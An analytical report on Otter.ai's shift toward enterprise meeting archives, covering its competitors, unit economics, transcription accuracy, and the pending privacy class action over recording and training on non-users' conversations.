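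Suppose a salesperson promises a customer a discount in March, and a colleague takes over the account in June. The colleague asks Otter what the salesperson promised. Otter finds the March conversation and checks Salesforce, the company's customer database, for a record of the discount. After the next call, it drafts an email in Gmail and adds a summary to a shared page.

Otter makes many of these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI assistants use other software. MCP also lets other assistants use Otter, so an employee can ask ChatGPT or Claude to write a proposal using the last five sales calls stored in Otter. This makes the archive more useful, but it also means employees see less of Otter itself. If they do all their work in Claude, their employer may start to ask why it needs Otter's chat as well.

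Otter already uses Claude for summaries, action items and chat, alongside its own models for recognising speech and identifying speakers, according to Anthropic's *Otter transforms meetings into lasting organizational knowledge with Claude*. Otter switched from another provider partly because Claude could read 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 words) at once. Otter also required Anthropic to keep none of its data. The account is undated, so Otter may have changed models since.

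Competitors can buy the same language models, so Otter needs an advantage elsewhere. Liang told UC Today that owning the speech technology makes Otter faster and cheaper, and Sacra's estimates partly support his claim about cost. Sacra puts the going rate for speech recognition at $0.02 a minute. At that rate, the 1,200 monthly minutes in the Pro plan would cost $24, almost three times the plan's lowest price. Most subscribers won't use every minute each month, but Sacra says 73% of Pro users reach their limit within four months. Otter could hardly earn a 70–80% gross margin on Pro users unless its own speech models cost much less to run.

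### How much of the archive already exists

Otter says that companies whose employees already use it will start with years of recorded conversations. But it would first have to gather those recordings from accounts that employees opened for themselves. Some of those employees will have left, and others may have recorded private conversations they don't want to share.

A company may also need fewer subscriptions than Otter would like, because one notetaker can record a meeting for everyone in it. If a random fifth of employees have Otter, 67% of five-person meetings will include at least one of them. If half have it, 97% will. The other employees would still need accounts to search the archive, so search is Otter's best argument for selling more seats.

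Some companies won't want a permanent archive, because opponents in a lawsuit can demand the transcripts. Granola lets customers delete them after 24 hours, and TBPN Digest's *Granola raises $125M Series C at $1.5B valuation* (2026) reported that for some customers this legal risk outweighs the value of keeping transcripts. Otter's retention settings address the same concern, but deleting transcripts makes the archive less useful.

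### Note-taking inside Zoom, Teams and Google Meet

Zoom includes transcription and meeting summaries in eligible paid plans, according to Simplify. Sacra reports that Microsoft Teams and Google Meet have also begun to bundle basic versions. These companies can add a feature for hundreds of millions of people overnight, as UC Today pointed out, and their customers' security staff don't have to approve a new supplier.

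Otter would cost a company with 1,000 employees about $240,000 a year at the Business plan's list price. The finance department will want to know what the company would get for that money beyond the notes it already has.

Otter responds that it works across Zoom, Teams and Google Meet, so all the notes end up in one place. Richard Tasker, an Otter product director, told Anthropic that the value lies in "everybody using the same AI meeting note taker". This argument is weak for employees who mostly talk to each other on Teams, because they can use Microsoft's notes. It is a good one for salespeople, who have to join whichever service the customer prefers, and for recruiters and consultants, who often have to do the same. If 200 of the 1,000 employees have jobs like these, the company can buy Otter for them alone for $48,000.

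Sales teams look like the most promising of these groups. Dina reported that they were among Otter's main early adopters. Sacra estimates that salespeople make up 31% of the users of AI notetakers but provide 68% of the revenue, partly because they pay $32 a month per person compared with $18 for other users. If these estimates are right, salespeople must also be more than two and a half times as likely to pay than other users.

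But other companies are pursuing the same customers. Gong, which records and analyses sales calls, had $298 million in ARR at the end of 2024, according to Asplund, and was growing by 28% a year. Otter is cheaper to try because its users can start free, but sales managers will often have to replace or duplicate a product they already pay for.

### Granola, Fireflies and a rival with the same backer

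Otter works with every meeting service, which distinguishes it from Microsoft but not from other specialists. Granola's *The AI Notepad for back-to-back meetings* promises the same for its app, which records the computer's audio without sending a bot. Investors bought $125 million of Granola's shares in March 2026. The Next Web's *London’s Granola raises $125M to turn meeting recordings into enterprise AI infrastructure* (2026) put Granola's valuation at $1.5 billion, six times what it was less than a year earlier.

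Granola also appears to be growing much faster than Otter. *Granola raises $125M at $1.5B valuation for its AI note-taking app* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Granola's revenue grew 250% in the quarter before its funding round. It is unclear whether that growth is measured against the previous quarter or the previous year, and Granola may have started from a small base. Like Otter, Granola has grown by word of mouth and is now adding team features to win whole companies as customers.

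Fireflies is closer to Otter in design and price. Everything-PR found that both products can search months of calls and that their business plans are similarly priced, with Otter's at about $20 per user a month. It recommended Fireflies for teams that want notes sent to a customer database and Otter for those that mainly search old conversations. Otter also sends notes to customer databases, so the two differ here only in emphasis.

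In June 2025, a tender offer in which employees sold some of their shares valued Fireflies at more than $1 billion. AfroTech reported that the company had been profitable since 2023 and had raised no capital since 2021. Asplund estimated its annual recurring revenue at only about $15 million, which would make the valuation at least 67 times revenue. Either the buyers expected very fast growth or the estimate was too low.

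| Company | Product | Latest funding or valuation | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | Notetaker, with or without a bot | $320 million, repayable (October 2026) | $100 million (March 2025) |
| Granola | Notetaker without a bot | $125 million at a $1.5 billion valuation (March 2026) | Unknown |
| Fireflies | Notetaker with a bot | Over $1 billion valuation (June 2025) | About $15 million (2025 estimate) |
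| Recall.ai | Meeting bots for other companies' software | $250 million valuation (2025) | $31 million (January 2026 estimate) |
| Wispr | Dictation, now also meeting notes | $280 million (August 2026) | Unknown |

In *Fireflies reaches $1 billion valuation, partners with Perplexity* (2025), Fireflies said that people at 75% of the Fortune 500 used its product. If that share hasn't fallen, at least 61% of the Fortune 500 have users of both products, because Fireflies' 75% and Otter's 86% add up to 161%. Fireflies can therefore also point to existing users when it pitches an enterprise contract to most of the companies that Otter hopes to convert.

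General Catalyst also finances another competitor, Superhuman (formerly Grammarly), which TechCrunch reported has bought the AI notetaker Fathom. General Catalyst may therefore be paying for two companies to advertise to the same sales teams. If they bid against each other for ads, both will pay more for each new customer.

New competitors can also enter without building much, because Recall.ai sells ready-made meeting bots for $0.80 to $1 per hour of recording, according to Sacra. Employers can also use these bots to build their own system. If five colleagues share 20 hours of meetings a month, Otter's Business plan would cost $100, while recording through Recall.ai would cost at most $20. Their employer would still have to pay for the summaries and for engineers to build the system, which makes sense only for a large employer. The grocery delivery company Instacart has done it, according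 to Sacra's *Recall.ai*.

Wispr, which started in dictation, where people speak instead of typing, raised $280 million, almost as much as Otter's financing (Dotson, 2026, *Wispr raises $280M to power up natural speech-to-text using AI*). Superwhisper, another dictation company, added a meeting recorder in October 2026 that runs entirely on the user's device, so recordings don't have to leave it. Its head of growth, Brendan James, told the Canadian news site BetaKit that "meeting tools are a dime a dozen".

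### The cost of removing the bot

Some customers find a meeting bot intrusive, and Otter's desktop app lets them record without one. But other people on the call then don't see Otter's name, so fewer of them sign up. Sacra's *Local Recording Weakens Otter's Viral Loop* describes this as a threat to the company's cheapest source of users.

Enterprise contracts could weaken that source further. Once a whole company has Otter, its internal meetings no longer introduce the product to new people. Calls with customers and suppliers still do, but employers may be least willing to have an unfamiliar bot on those calls. Otter should probably accept the lost signups, because a free user is worth little on average and refusing to offer bot-free recording would send companies to Granola.

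### Whether teams stay longer than individuals

There are no published figures for churn or active users, and the available hints about usage vary widely. Anthropic says Otter summarizes 50 million meetings a year, which implies about half a million regular users if each records two meetings a week. But Anthropic also says Otter processes "millions of meetings" every day. Two million each working day would be about 500 million a year, or roughly 5 million regular users at the same rate. Even then, most of Otter's registered users would be inactive.

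Liang told Sriram that enterprise customers are more likely to stay because teams use the product together. This is plausible because an individual can stop paying after one quiet month, whereas a team that leaves must agree on a replacement and may lose a shared archive. Sacra reports that sales teams have higher 12-month retention than other users of AI notetakers, though it gives no percentage.

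Otter's links to other software reduce this advantage. Its enterprise features include an API, which lets a company copy transcripts into its own systems and keep them if it changes notetakers. Security-conscious buyers will probably insist on this, so Otter can't easily lock them in.

Enterprise users also leave in larger groups. If 1,000 individuals each have a 5% chance of cancelling every month, their number falls gradually to about 540 after a year. A company with 1,000 seats usually keeps paying until its contract ends, when one manager can cancel them all. Most contracts that Otter signs in 2027 will come up for renewal in 2028 or later, so low churn in the first year will be weak evidence that customers are satisfied. The share of covered employees who use Otter every week would be a better early sign.

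### Accuracy and time saved

Metronome, a billing software company, puts the accuracy of Otter's transcripts at "up to 95%". An hour of conversation contains about 9,000 words, so even at 95% accuracy around 450 would be wrong. Most errors are harmless to someone who was in the meeting, but a wrong price or a missing "not" is more serious, especially in an archive that people search months later.

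The risk grows when Otter acts on its transcripts. Liang told UC Today that a person should approve "high-impact" actions, but he counts sending data to Salesforce as low-impact. A sales manager might disagree if the software records the wrong contract value and the company uses it in a revenue forecast. Otter links action items to the original words, which makes errors easier to find, but only if someone checks.

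Otter's evidence on time saved comes mostly from satisfied customers. On its home page, *Otter Meeting Agent*, a sales executive at Aiden Technologies says her team gets 33% of its time back. In a 40-hour week that is 13 hours, more than three times the four hours reported in Otter's own surveys. Tim Draper, whose firm Draper Associates has invested in Otter, also endorses the product.

Gay told TechCrunch that people in back-to-back meetings spend the first 20 minutes of each one recapping the last. If so, someone with 15 one-hour meetings a week loses five hours to recaps. But a written summary saves that time only if everyone reads it beforehand. If reading it takes each person five minutes, Otter could save them at most 15 minutes per meeting.

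A large employer could test Otter before signing a contract by giving it to half of its sales teams, chosen at random, and comparing their meeting length, hours spent on follow-up and completed sales with those of the other half over three months. The comparison teams should keep the notetaker built into Zoom or Microsoft Teams, since the company would use that if it didn't buy Otter.

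## The privacy lawsuits against Otter

Otter's bot records everyone in a meeting, including people without Otter accounts. One of them, Justin Brewer of San Jacinto, California, sued Otter in federal court on 15 August 2025. He had joined a Zoom call that February in which another participant used the notetaker. In his complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), he alleges that Otter recorded him without his consent and uses such recordings to train its speech-recognition models.

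Three more suits followed within weeks. One accuses Otter of violating an Illinois biometric data law by collecting voiceprints (Bloomberg Law, *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection*, 2025). In another, Chaka Theus of Los Angeles alleged that Otter joins meetings silently once a user connects a calendar (MLex, *Otter.AI accused of illegally transcribing private meetings in US lawsuit*, 2025). A judge had combined the suits by late October (Mealey's, *Judge Joins Cases Against Otter.ai Related To Notetaker App Privacy Concerns*, 2025).

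In August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee ruled that the main claims against Otter were plausible enough to continue. No later ruling has appeared, and no court has decided whether Otter broke any law. Lee has not decided whether the plaintiffs can represent everyone Otter recorded, so the case is still a proposed class action.

### One person's consent or everyone's

Suppose four people are on a call and one of them uses Otter. Federal wiretap law generally requires only one participant's consent, so the Otter user's own agreement would make the recording lawful under that law. But the California Invasion of Privacy Act requires all four to agree.

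Under an exception in the federal law, one person's consent doesn't count if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that Otter's purpose was to take people's conversations and profit by training its models on them, according to the law firm MoFo. The day before the ruling, another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, called the exception a significant hurdle in *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), because the appeals court that covers California requires a purpose other than the recording itself. Judge Lee found the plaintiffs' theory plausible, but it still looks like the weakest of the main claims because it depends on a court accepting that training a model on someone's speech is a separate wrong.

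In Illinois, a company must give people notice and get a written release before it collects their biometric data. Otter tells speakers apart by making a print of each voice, and its lawyers can still argue that the law doesn't cover this kind of identifier. If they lose that argument, Otter will be in a difficult position, because a person who sees the bot and stays on the call may have implicitly agreed to be recorded but hasn't signed a release.

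### Whether Otter is a tool or an eavesdropper

Otter's main defence is that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. On this view, the bot is like a tape recorder that someone brings to a meeting, so California's wiretapping rule, which applies to outsiders who listen in, would not cover it.

Judges have used two tests to decide when a software company counts as an outsider. Under the "extension" test, the company is an outsider if it uses the conversation for its own purposes, while under the "capability" test, being able to do so is enough. In August 2025, another judge in the same court chose the capability test in a case about software that takes pizza orders, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Both tests are a problem for Otter because its privacy policy describes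 training on customers' recordings.

Judge Lee let the eavesdropping claim proceed because she found it plausible that Otter kept and used the conversations for its own commercial purposes, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). She has not ruled on liability, so O'Connell overstates the order in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, which tells financial advisers that a court has held that a notetaker company can be a "liable eavesdropper".

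Otter's customers could also face legal trouble if Otter successfully argues that it is only a tool, like a tape recorder. The customer would then be the one who made the recording, and California separately prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. Companies considering an enterprise contract may therefore ask Otter to cover their legal costs if someone sues them.

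Otter also argued that the plaintiffs had not suffered the concrete injury that a federal lawsuit requires. Judge Lee said at the hearing on 3 August that she was "not persuaded" (Miller, *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*, 2026). Ten days later she ruled that recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations without consent was a plausible injury (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026).

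Google had more success with this defence in July, in a suit over its Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The same court dismissed that complaint because the plaintiffs couldn't identify any personal information that Gemini had accessed, according to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026). The plaintiffs could also switch the features off. Brewer, by contrast, can point to a particular call, and he has no Otter account where he could change a setting.

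Otter won part of its motion. The judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims. She also dismissed the invasion-of-privacy claims of every plaintiff except one, who had described a call with a medical provider. O'Connell said it wasn't enough for the others to call their conversations "sensitive". The plaintiffs may revise and refile most of the dismissed claims.

### What Otter tells people and what it keeps

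The bot is visible, but according to Brewer's complaint, it asks only the host for permission if the host has no Otter account. If the host has connected an account, the bot may join without asking anyone. Otter can email participants before a scheduled meeting, but that setting was off by default when Brewer sued. Only the host could turn the bot off during a call, whereas the rival service Read.ai let any participant stop the recording.

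Brewer says he had no reason to suspect that Otter itself, rather than the person using it, would obtain and keep what he said on the call. He doesn't say that he failed to notice the bot. Much of the case may depend on this distinction, because a bot in the list of participants shows that someone is taking notes, but not that a company will train its software on the conversation. According to Bleicher and Landis, a plaintiff suing SoundHound, whose voice agent answered her call to a Chipotle restaurant, makes the same argument about a message warning that the call "will be recorded".

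Otter does disclose the training in its privacy policy. In the September 2024 version, which Brewer quotes, Otter says it trains its models on "de-identified" audio and on transcripts that may contain personal information. Otter asks the account holder for explicit permission only when it wants to review a particular recording manually. It tells account holders to get any necessary permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". Those people have little reason to read the policy, and Brewer says the bot gives them no link to it.

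Brewer objects that Otter doesn't explain how it de-identifies audio. The objection is reasonable because people say names aloud in meetings and a voice alone can identify the speaker.

Otter's deletion rules are also vague. In its *Data retention policy*, published on Slack's website, Otter says it stores personal information "for as long as necessary to fulfill the purposes" set out in its privacy policy. One of those purposes is training, which has no natural end, so the plaintiffs argue that Otter can keep conversations indefinitely, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). Business customers can set their own retention periods, but people without an account can't. Barnes & Thornburg warned that when an employer blocks Otter, this doesn't delete the data Otter already holds.

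Otter has set stricter terms for Anthropic, an outside supplier. Their zero-retention agreement should prevent Anthropic from training on the conversations later, but the plaintiffs are suing over the models that Otter trains itself.

### What the case could cost

California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Federal law allows $10,000 or $100 a day, whichever is greater, according to O'Connell. At $5,000 each, 64,000 Californians would be owed $320 million, the full amount of General Catalyst's financing. Sacra estimates that each meeting includes 7.5 people who are new to Otter. At that rate, the bot would record 64,000 new people in about 8,500 meetings. Otter has transcribed more than a billion meetings, though not all were in California and many took place before the period the suit covers.

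A settlement for much less is more likely than the legal maximum, because Otter couldn't pay the maximum and the plaintiffs would gain little by bankrupting the company. If a class of 5 million people settled for $10 each, for example, Otter would owe $50 million, half of its last disclosed annual recurring revenue.

The plaintiffs must also persuade the judge to let them sue as a class. Brewer wants to represent people Otter has recorded in the United States since August 2023 and in California since August 2021, excluding account holders and hosts who authorised the bot. Otter can argue that consent varied from meeting to meeting, because some hosts warned their guests and others didn't. That argument is weaker in Illinois, where a spoken warning can't replace a written release.

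Otter would probably have to pay any settlement from its own cash, because General Catalyst's fund pays for sales and marketing. Otter also needs that cash for its share of each campaign. It hasn't published its cash balance, but it last sold shares in 2021, so it may not have much to spare.

General Catalyst presumably knew about the case, since the ruling came almost ten weeks before the deal. Its willingness to lend suggests it considers the risk manageable, though the contract may let it stop making advances if Otter loses. The court took a year just to decide which claims could proceed. If the case goes to trial, Otter will probably still be spending the fund's money then.

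### How the notetaker might have to change

Brewer also wants the court to stop Otter from collecting people's conversations without consent and to make it destroy those it already has. Losing old recordings would damage the searchable archive that Otter is trying to sell to companies. Destroying them might not undo the training, though. Granola acknowledges that it can't extract data from a model once training is complete, and the same is probably true of Otter's models.

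Otter might instead have to ask everyone on a call for permission. With four other participants, it could record 81% of meetings if each person were 95% likely to agree, but only 66% if each were 90% likely. Every refusal would leave a meeting out of the archive, and fewer people would see the bot, which advertises Otter.

Recording without a bot doesn't solve the consent problem. In July 2026 a plaintiff sued Granola over this design, arguing that people can't consent to a notetaker they don't know is there. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg considers Granola's position on notice worse than Otter's because Otter sends a visible bot. Otter's desktop app records without one, so it loses that advantage unless the user tells the other participants they're being recorded. Customers can't easily avoid privacy concerns by switching to Fireflies, which faces lawsuits in Illinois over voiceprints.

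Otter could make a smaller change and stop training on the speech of people who have no account. It would lose some training data but weaken the plaintiffs' best argument for treating it as an outsider. To satisfy the capability test, Otter would probably also have to give up the right to use those recordings. The change would protect Otter only in future meetings, but it seems worth making even if Otter expects to win.

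### Employers and universities that restrict Otter

Some organisations have already restricted AI notetakers. In May 2026 the American health insurer BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina barred them, including Otter, from its company training sessions (*AI Note-Taking Is Prohibited Effective Immediately*, 2026). It was concerned that a supplier's terms might allow the supplier to train models on the insurer's data. The University of Otago in New Zealand forbids Otter and similar services unless it has approved them for the kind of information people expect to discuss.

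Other universities have given advice rather than imposed a ban. San José State University's *Third-party AI “Assistants” in Zoom* advises against Otter because the university has no contract with the company to protect sensitive data. At Carleton College, Vosburg warned that Otter may keep joining meetings long after someone stops using it if their calendar is still connected.

These few cases don't show how common such restrictions are. Some of the restrictions could help Otter sell enterprise contracts. San José State objects to the lack of a contract, and Otter would willingly sign one. The insurer would need more, probably a written promise not to train on its meetings. MoFo recommends that organisations ask notetaker companies to agree to use recordings only to provide the service.

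Restrictions by people outside the customer's company are harder for Otter to deal with. Corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), which cites The New York Times. A salesperson whose employer has approved Otter still can't use the bot if the buyer's lawyer removes it from the call. This would affect sales teams most, since many of their most valuable meetings are with other companies.
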